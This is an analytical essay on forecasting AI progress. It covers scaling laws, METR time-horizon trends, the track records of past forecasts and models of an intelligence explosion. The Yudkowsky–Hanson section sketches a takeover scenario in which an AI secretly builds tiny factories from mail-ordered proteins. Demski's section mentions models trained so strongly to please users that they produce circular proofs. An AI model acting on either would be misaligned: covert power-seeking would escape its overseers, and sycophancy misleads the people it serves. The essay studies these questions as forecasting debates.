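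Repeated attempts are especially useful when a computer can check the answers. If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 100 independent attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. Its pre-training loss is the same whether it makes one attempt or 100.

The pre-training laws still have some use. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examines the best scores that models with a given amount of pre-training compute can reach, whatever their developers do afterwards. These scores stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where they kept rising. We would expect this if reinforcement learning helps most where answers are easy to check. So pre-training compute may still be a fair guide to how much a model can know, but a poor one to how well it can do mathematics.

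Later training can reverse the benefit of more pre-training. In 2025 Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both had the same further training on instructions, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2 percent worse on standard tests.

Reinforcement learning may have its own scaling laws. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used over 400,000 hours of processor time in experiments and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. They used the early part of a 100,000-hour run to forecast the rest. But their curves cover problems similar to those used in training, and the score at which they level off depends on the training method. A full forecast would need separate curves for pre-training, reinforcement learning and reasoning time, as well as an account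 of how the three combine, and no such account is well established.

### Learning mechanics

An explanatory theory would derive these curves instead of fitting them. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging from five lines of research. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe how training moves a network's parameters, much as physical mechanics describes how forces move objects.

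Some theorists study networks simple enough to solve exactly. Take a network that just multiplies its input by two adjustable numbers in turn, and let $a$ be the product of the two. If the correct product is $s$ and both numbers start out small and equal, then training with very small steps changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a)$$

While $a$ is tiny, so is the rate, and nothing seems to happen. Then $a$ rises quickly and levels off at $s$. Larger networks of this type learn many patterns, starting with the strongest, which have the largest $s$. If $a$ starts at 0.001, a pattern with $s = 3$ gets halfway to $s$ after 1.3 units of time, and one with $s = 1$ after 3.5. So a smooth training procedure can produce sudden learning that isn't caused by the scoring rule.

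Other theorists imagine a network of infinite width, as physicists imagine a gas with infinitely many molecules. They found that such a network behaves in one of two ways, depending on how they scale its starting parameters. In the "lazy" case the parameters hardly change during training, which makes the mathematics easy, but the network develops new internal features only in the "rich" case. Work on the rich case led to what is probably the theory's most useful result so far, a way to tune the step size on a narrow network and reuse it on a much wider one. Simon and colleagues count this result as part of a separate line of research, which aims to understand each setting of the training procedure and eventually remove the need to tune it.

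Theorists also look for simple laws in measurements of training. Scaling laws are the best-known example, but theorists can better explain another law, which concerns the steepness of the loss. Suppose that near the bottom of a valley the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}s\theta^2$, where $s$ is now the steepness of the valley's sides. A training step of size $\eta$ multiplies $\theta$ by $1 - \eta s$. If $\eta$ is 0.01 and $s$ is 150, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −0.5, so $\theta$ shrinks toward zero. If $s$ is 250, each step multiplies $\theta$ by −1.5, so it moves further from zero. The boundary is at $s = 2/\eta$, which is 200 here. When researchers train real networks on all the data at each step, the steepness tends to climb to about $2/\eta$ and stay there. Theorists have a good account of why it stays there, but not of why it climbs in realistic networks.

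The last line of research is about similarities between networks. For example, image generators with quite different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random starting point. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that a simple explanation exists, though they acknowledge that how similar two networks seem can depend on how you compare them.

What the theory can't yet do is calculate the exponents of a scaling law from the data and the network. Researchers have proposed many explanations for why the curves are power laws at all. In one of them, which Eric Michaud and colleagues put forward in 2023, a model learns a great many separate skills, each one all at once, beginning with those that come up most often. Suppose the $k$th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$. Once the model has learned $n$ skills, the loss from the rest is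 proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)^2} + \frac{1}{(n+2)^2} + \dots \approx \frac{1}{n}$$

The total loss therefore falls along a smooth power law even though each skill appears suddenly. If this is right, you could know the exact loss curve and still not know which skill will appear next.

Simon and colleagues don't expect learning mechanics to answer that sort of question alone. They compare it to physics, the study of a trained network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities and goals to psychology. Predicting what a cat will do likewise requires other sciences, even for a physicist who understands every force in it.

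### The case for a theory of data

Sceptics reply that the theory has mostly explained things engineers already knew and has barely reached the leading models. The main exception is the rule for reusing step sizes, which engineers could have found by experiment. Simon and colleagues answer that most sciences took decades to develop, that researchers have only recently had modern networks to study, and that theories of small parts of the process are already useful. These are reasonable arguments for continuing the work, but they only weakly support the group's confidence that the theory will arrive.

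Another objection is that theorists should study the data instead. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs with random labels. The networks memorised the labels perfectly but could only guess at new images. When the same networks were trained with the same procedure on the correct labels, they classified new images well. A theory that covers only the network and the procedure can't explain the difference, because only the data changed.

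Data can't be the whole explanation either. A program that stores every labelled photograph and recognises only exact copies would fail on new images whatever labels it had. Simon and colleagues agree that both parts are necessary and list a theory of natural data among their open problems. The theory of data looks like the harder part, because many of the models that theorists can solve learn from random numbers, and nobody has a comparably simple description of what a large collection of English text contains.

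That gap limits what anyone can forecast about particular abilities. Whether a model will learn to design a pathogen depends on what its training text includes about biology and which tasks its developers reward, and a general theory of how networks learn covers neither. Scaling exponents are a more realistic target, and Simon and colleagues expect theorists to be able to predict them within a decade. Researchers could test a prediction by training a family of models on a new kind of data and measuring how quickly the loss falls with scale.

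## Extending capability trends into the future

The trend lines that people quote most often in arguments about future AI are cruder than scaling laws, because they only plot the best models' capabilities against their release dates. Nobody has a theory of why such a line should be straight. Its slope depends on investment, chip production and new training methods, and no known law relates these factors. Someone who extends the line is predicting from past records alone, as the Babylonian astronomers did, but with about seven years of records instead of nearly five centuries.

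### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The best-known trend line comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sought a single scale for models as far apart as GPT-2 and the systems of 2025. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them, using their own estimates for the 21 without timings. Picking the right kind of file from a list of four takes 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. A timed task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour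 task.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted this curve to its results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $p$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the study, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Models typically reached 80 percent success only on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, or about 22 minutes for o3. That makes $\beta$ about 0.86. On a task four times as long as its horizon, or 7 hours and 20 minutes, o3 would have about a 23 percent chance of success.

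METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard tasks are for people, not how long an AI can work alone, and that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every task as long as its time horizon. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

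In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents may succeed less often on longer tasks because they have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent's chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is then $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon would be 80 percent reliable on tasks of up to 77 minutes, but 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to three and a half minutes. The measured gap between the task lengths for 50 and 80 percent success is somewhat wider than this, so Ord's idea is only an approximation. It still helps explain how a model can complete some very long tasks and yet be too unreliable to do short ones unsupervised.

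### From four hours to a month of work

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, since GPT-2 managed two seconds in 2019. Suppose the best model can now do four-hour tasks and you want to know when one will do tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. The number of doublings is

$$\log_2 \frac{160}{4} \approx 5.3$$

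These doublings take about 37 months at seven months each, or about 21 months at four months each. Kwa and colleagues used a similar definition of a month and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Both rates are in use because METR changed its method. In January 2026 it released a new version of the tests, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. METR (2026) reported that the doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days under either version. For models released since 2023, however, the estimate fell from 165 days under the old version to 131, a little over four months, under the new one. Much of that apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks.

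In February METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 160 hours would take another 3.7 doublings. A model with that horizon would arrive around June 2027 at the recent rate of doubling and around February 2028 at the long-run rate. At either rate, the new data make the projected date earlier.

### Why the date could be wrong

Some of the uncertainty is ordinary noise in the fit. The margin of error on the original doubling time ran from 166 to 240 days, so the 37 months could be anywhere from 29 to 42. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error in the horizons is less serious for forecasting, because it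 shifts every forecast by the same amount, while an error in the doubling time grows with every doubling. If every horizon is 2.3 times too long, each forecast is 1.2 doublings too early, or about eight months at the slower rate.

ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. That would make those tasks seem shorter than they are, so the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

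Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. Most of that rise was within the range where difficulty hardly changes, so the later rise to several hours is more impressive than the straight trend line suggests.

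A bigger danger is that the slope will change. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of compute spending. A developer that uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by 50 by moving half of its compute there, but only once. But AI may also be speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Extending the past trend in a straight line can't show which of these effects will be larger.

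### Test tasks and real work

Even if the trend continues perfectly, it describes METR's tasks, and most jobs aren't like them. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that a computer scores every task, that none involves interacting with others, that mistakes have consequences in few of them, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace a large share of office workers.

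METR had tested for part of this. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved on them at a similar rate to the tidier ones. The researchers also gave METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. So a "two-hour" task on METR's scale could be one that an experienced employee finishes in 7 to 24 minutes.

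In 2026, AI companies began to publish data on their own work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses these data to calculate that agents reach 80 percent success on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extending METR's trend line would have suggested.

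The 33-fold gap is less of a problem than it looks. The longer horizon in this comparison comes from converting scores on Epoch's index into hours, not from a measurement by METR. And if OpenAI's task lengths are based on the times of people who know its code well, the difference between employees and contractors would account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving a gap of roughly 2- to 7-fold. OpenAI also reports faster progress at lower success rates. In March its agents succeeded at 23 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded at 35 percent of tasks that take four to eight hours, so the task length they could manage at a 23 percent success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

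These figures are compatible with Naam's if agents have become able to attempt much harder work without becoming dependable at easier work. Naam's figure matters more to an employer who wants to hand over a task without checking the result. OpenAI's figures suggest that progress on benchmarks is followed by progress in real work, after a considerable delay. However, OpenAI measured its own product, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents during those months.

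### Running out of long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its upper limit was hard to estimate. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but Lee reports that the range ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate, so the model could have been far ahead of the trend or right on it. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tests.

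*WeirdML Time Horizons* provides a check on the slope by applying the method to a separate set of machine learning problems. It finds that time horizons double every 4.8 months, rising from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6. Both horizons are several times longer than METR's, but the slope is similar. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human completion times are language models' estimates rather than measurements.

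In November 2026 METR published a harder set of tests, with much longer tasks and some that have no clear right answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use these tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to examine the skills needed for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

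### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the pace of AI with Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop training from human feedback. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky expected it to be more erratic. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest such contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his own probability as below 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as above 16 percent.

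In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time allowed to human contestants. Each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of at least 16 percent and Christiano 8 percent, so the result is evidence for Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one. If no AI had won gold, that would have been evidence for Christiano's view by only 92 to 84. Both thought gold unlikely, but one such surprise doesn't show that a forecast was poor, because events given a 16 percent chance should happen about one time in six. Christiano had also given only a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, and both models failed to solve it.

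Forecasts of sudden acceleration have failed too. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably good arguments that a large increase in reinforcement learning would take horizons to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. The simple trend was closer. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubling every 207 days would have given about 2 hours and 45 minutes for GPT-5. It would also have given about 5 hours by February 2026, which is less than half of METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6, though at the very edge of its range.

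In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the time horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance of a figure between 15 and 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she judged this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would end the year at about 63 hours, well above her range. At the slower long-run rate, it would reach about 36 hours, which is within her range. But the measured range for Opus 4.6 already runs from below 15 hours to above 40, so the measurement is too imprecise to score her forecast properly.

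Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, are even harder to score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND in April, reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on compute, and the extension of trends. Forecasts from all four methods had moved towards earlier dates, but none of the methods had a record that anyone could check. You can check a weather forecaster's "80 percent" by counting how often it rains on the days given that forecast. This isn't possible for AGI, which will arrive at most once and has not arrived yet.

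The surveys also give reason for caution. In the latest large one, the median expert expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Deploying machines takes longer than building them, but 69 years is a very large gap, and Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They think the shift towards earlier dates is more credible because it appears across independent methods, but the methods aren't very independent, since the people who use them have all been watching the same models improve.

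### Tasks that machines can't do yet

Trends can be extrapolated only for tasks at which machines have already had some success. Erdil (2025), in the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolators therefore miss most of what matters. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to be good at tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules. This soon became a poor guide because neural networks could learn from data instead. Economists then described AI as a machine for making cheap predictions, which fitted the systems of the mid-2010s but not the later ones that generated text and pictures. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, omitted answering questions, programming, mathematics and making images.

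Erdil thinks a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu repeats the mistake. Acemoglu started from estimates that language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that automation would be worth the cost for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Saving about 15 percent on each would raise output by less than 1 percent over ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable if AI only gets better at what it could already do.

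For tasks that machines can't yet do, Erdil recommends reasoning from the human brain, which shows that the tasks are possible. A brain performs something like $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a person reaches 30 in about a billion seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes about $10^{24}$ operations. Developers already use more than that, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution needed at most $10^{45}$ operations to find one, while developers have used perhaps $10^{30}$ so far and may use a thousand times more by 2030. If the amount needed to find such a method is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 factors of ten between those limits, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20 percent. Erdil halves this to allow for mistakes in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse method with more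 compute.

The calculation's result depends on the upper limit. If evolution needed only $10^{40}$ operations, the 20 percent becomes 30 percent. Erdil's comparison of the two methods is also uneven. The essay lists several failures of extrapolation, but its best-known example of reasoning from the brain is Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which can't be judged yet.

Other researchers had concluded that jobs requiring scientific skill would resist automation by language models. Erdil predicted the opposite from first principles, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, but there was no selection pressure for scientific reasoning. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this prediction well.

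### The dispute over novel tasks

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue between AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, discusses whether past successes tell us anything about truly new tasks. Demski gave roughly a 50 percent chance that an AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit would exist by 2029. Benson-Tilsen tried to write out the reasoning behind such confidence. The argument is that AI systems keep succeeding at tasks they couldn't do before, so even if they still do much worse at truly novel or creative tasks, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too. Benson-Tilsen asked what justified that last step, and asked people not to reply "obviously".

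Tsvi thinks that a powerful mind requires many ideas about how to learn, that evolution found them through an enormously rich search, and that people have found only a few. The successes of current systems aren't strong evidence that they have the rest. A person with all the information in a language model could do far more with it. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it, whereas Tsvi thinks language models copy ideas that people had.

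Demski began by extrapolating from past models. GPT-1 wrote like a young schoolchild in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped just at the human level. Tsvi answered that this wouldn't be odd, since the training text comes from humans, and Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

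Demski's better argument was about how training works. A model that imitates human text can't be expected to go far beyond what humans write. But people can recognise a better answer than they could produce, so training on their judgements raises the limit. When a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, training can reward whatever reasoning succeeds, and the limit no longer depends on human ability. Demski thought this might eventually lead to something like the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which is everything that follows from combining things people already know. On how much text models need, he pointed to the BabyLM competition, in which small models reached about GPT-2's level from roughly as much language as a child encounters.

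An audience member objected that Demski was playing whack-a-mole. He could suggest a fix for each weakness that Tsvi named, but there would always be others that nobody had thought of. Demski replied that developers can try again whenever they fail, so they don't need a general solution in advance. This is a good reply to the claim that progress will stop, but it gives less support to his predicted date, because how long progress takes depends on how many weaknesses developers have to fix.

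Demski conceded that the models of the time made basic errors when he asked for a slightly unusual application of category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, even though they explained the textbook material without a mistake. When he asked them to prove a new theorem, they usually assumed what they were supposed to prove. Newer versions made the same error, but it was harder to spot. He suspected that the models had the ability to do better, but that developers had trained them too strongly to satisfy the user.

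### The proofs of 2026

That evidence is now out of date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day.

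Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. Computers can calculate the determinant of a huge table efficiently. The proofs show that any formula-like procedure for the permanent needs a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

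These results refute the claim that language models can only rearrange proofs they have read, since no proof of these theorems existed. They also support Demski's suspicion about the errors he had seen. Lean rejects a proof that assumes its own conclusion, so models whose proofs had to pass Lean's check couldn't succeed by sounding convincing. Anyone who took the failures of 2025 as a sign of a permanent limit would have been proved wrong within 18 months.

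The new proofs don't settle whether models can originate ideas in Tsvi's sense. Every theorem follows from axioms that people already accept, so any proof lies within Demski's deductive closure. It would be more telling if mathematicians went on to use concepts from the proofs for other problems, as often happens with great human proofs, but it is too early to know whether they will. People also chose the problems, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proofs also don't resolve Tsvi's point about what a person with the same knowledge could do, because no such person exists.

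The proofs do suggest that novelty was the wrong criterion for deciding how far to extend the trend. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be highly novel, but a computer could check it. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, a task that METR's staff do routinely. According to Newsroom America, the staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and none of the six in Epoch AI's test of real work met the standard for employees. On this evidence, it's reasonable to extend the trend to harder problems whose answers a computer can check, including unsolved ones. For work that only an experienced person can judge, there are few measurements to extend. METR could start a trend line for such work by repeating the evaluation-design task with each new model and publishing how many of the designs its researchers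 would use.

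## Forecasting an intelligence explosion without a theory of intelligence

Some of the boldest forecasts about AI come from reasoning about what would happen if a machine were intelligent enough to do AI research, rather than from extending a trend. The usual prediction is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the methods that produce AI systems and so speeds up its own improvement.

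### Good's argument and its missing number

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

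An explosion requires more than each machine being able to design a better one. Suppose a machine with an ability of 100 designs one with 110, which designs one with 115, which designs one with 117.5, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. To predict an explosion, Good needed to know how much an increase in intelligence speeds up the next increase, and he gave no number for that.

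A simple equation shows how much depends on the number:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = cI^k$$

$I$ is the machine's intelligence, $c$ is how fast it improves at the start, and $k$ is how strongly intelligence feeds back into further improvement. If $k$ is 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. If $k$ is 0.5, it improves 1.4 times as fast, and if $k$ is 1.5, it improves 2.8 times as fast. Starting from $I = 1$ with $c = 0.5$ a year, the equation gives these results:

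| | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.1 | 4 |
| $k = 1$ | 1.65 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| $k = 1.5$ | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | infinite |

No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so in the last case the equation must stop applying before four years have passed, when the machine reaches some limit that the equation leaves out. Still, the three machines are only 14 percent apart after a year, even though their futures are very different. Estimates of AI models' time horizons can be off by a factor of two, and we couldn't use early measurements with that much error to tell which future was coming.

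### What "I" would have to measure

The value of $k$ also depends on the scale. Suppose a company's models gain 10 points a year on an index like Epoch AI's, with the steepness $\alpha$ set at 0.1. Growth on the index is linear, so $k$ is 0. But each 10 points multiplies the odds that a model solves a given task by about 2.7. If you measure intelligence by those odds, it grows exponentially and $k$ is 1.

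$k$ has a definite meaning only if you measure whatever feeds back into the process on a ratio scale. The obvious candidate is research speed, so that a system with $I = 2$ makes as much progress on AI in one year as today's researchers make in two. You could measure that, but it isn't what most people mean by intelligence. You would need separate evidence to infer from a system's research speed how good it would be at persuading people or designing weapons.

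### Hanson asks for tested concepts

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated these forecasts with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could improve itself until it was more powerful than the rest of the world. In *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson pointed out that factories depend on distant suppliers, which would make it harder for an AI to build what it needed in secret. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could order proteins by mail and use them to make tiny factories. Hanson replied that this assumed an extreme degree of intelligence in a "week-old box".

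Hanson made a more general complaint soon afterwards, in a post called "Test Near, Apply Far". He argued that inventing new concepts is far too easy, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Someone who explains the huge voids in the distant universe with a new kind of matter should look for that matter nearby. Likewise, someone who forecasts the effects of intelligent machines should use ideas that many researchers have already checked against data, such as economists' theories of growth.

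Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of humans using only concepts they could have tested beforehand. Hanson conceded that creatures who knew only the Earth's earlier history might not have had enough evidence to do it well.

Yudkowsky's longer reply was that past data rarely support only one concept. His example was Moore's Law, the trend for computer chips to double in power about every 18 months. The data fit a doubling every 18 months of calendar time, but they fit a doubling every 18 months of researchers' thinking time equally well, because human researchers have always thought at the same speed. The two claims give different predictions if the researchers are themselves programs running on the chips. Under the second, the researchers think twice as fast after the first doubling, so the next doubling takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on, with infinitely many doublings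 within three years. In the growth equation, this change raises $k$ from 1 to 2.

He used this to distinguish strong feedback from weak feedback, though he didn't consider it realistic. To show the difference, he imagined giving engineers at the chip maker Intel computers from ten years earlier or ten years in the future. He guessed that the doubling time for chips would change from 18 months to 19 or 17, respectively, so the fact that chip designers use computers hardly affects the trend. If the engineers themselves ran on the computers, the same change would affect their progress enormously.

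Yudkowsky was right that the data allow several interpretations, but some of those don't include an explosion, so this counts against his own forecast too. He also asked Hanson how many new assumptions a model could contain before it no longer counted as tested. Hanson's own model combined the number of workers and how fast they think into a single quantity, labour. Yudkowsky objected that a hundred times as many researchers achieve less than the original group would if it worked for a hundred times as long, because adding people can't speed up some kinds of work.

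Hanson's tested concepts also led him to expect rapid change. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson's growth models implied that an economy with machine workers would double every one to twelve months, whereas the world economy now takes a couple of decades. The two disagreed mostly about whether growth would be spread across the whole economy or concentrated in one machine, and whether it would keep accelerating.

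### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would either run out of improvements quickly or explode. Steady growth would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought very unlikely. But a fairly gentle takeoff needs less of a coincidence than he suggested. $k$ has to be exactly 1 for exponential growth to last forever, but only close to 1 for growth to stay roughly exponential over a few years. With the same starting values as before, four years of growth gives 6.2 for $k = 0.9$, 7.4 for $k = 1$ and 9.3 for $k = 1.1$. When $k$ is 1.1, the equation doesn't reach infinity for 20 years.

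He also doubted then that any mathematics could predict the path of an explosion, because the path would include too many sudden jumps and bottlenecks. Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the missing number as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself. He described three possibilities.

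In a fizzle, the returns shrink so fast that reinvesting them gains almost nothing. Suppose the return on $w$ units of thought is the natural logarithm of $w$. An AI that invests a million units gets back about 14, and reinvesting those 14 adds only about 0.00001. In what he called combustion, AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking and economic growth speeds up smoothly. In an explosion, one AI reinvests its gains so quickly that it far surpasses everyone else.

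Yudkowsky favoured the explosion hypothesis, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence hadn't become drastically harder to find. He admitted that this argument was greatly oversimplified. His main proposal, which was close to what Hanson had asked for, was that each side should write down its curve of returns and name the historical facts that would refute it.

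### Estimating the returns to research

The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that nobody has adequately supported. He saw good reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, any accelerating process is eventually limited by whichever step can't be sped up, and in areas such as chess, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in performance.

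The chess example also depends on the scale. Chess ratings rise steadily as computing power grows exponentially, but each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the gains are also exponential when measured by those odds.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's Law took 18 times as many researchers as it had about four decades earlier, in the early 1970s. This supports Thorstad less than it seems to, because ideas got harder to find far more slowly than chips improved. Chip density doubled about 21 times over that period, while the number of researchers doubled only about 4.2 times, so each doubling of research effort yielded about five doublings in density.

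Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, applies this kind of calculation to AI software. They imagine that AI systems do all AI research while hardware stays fixed, so any further progress has to come from better software. They define $r$ as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

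Their toy model shows why the threshold is $r = 1$. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, so progress speeds up, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, so Thorstad's point about ideas doesn't show which one to expect. Progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

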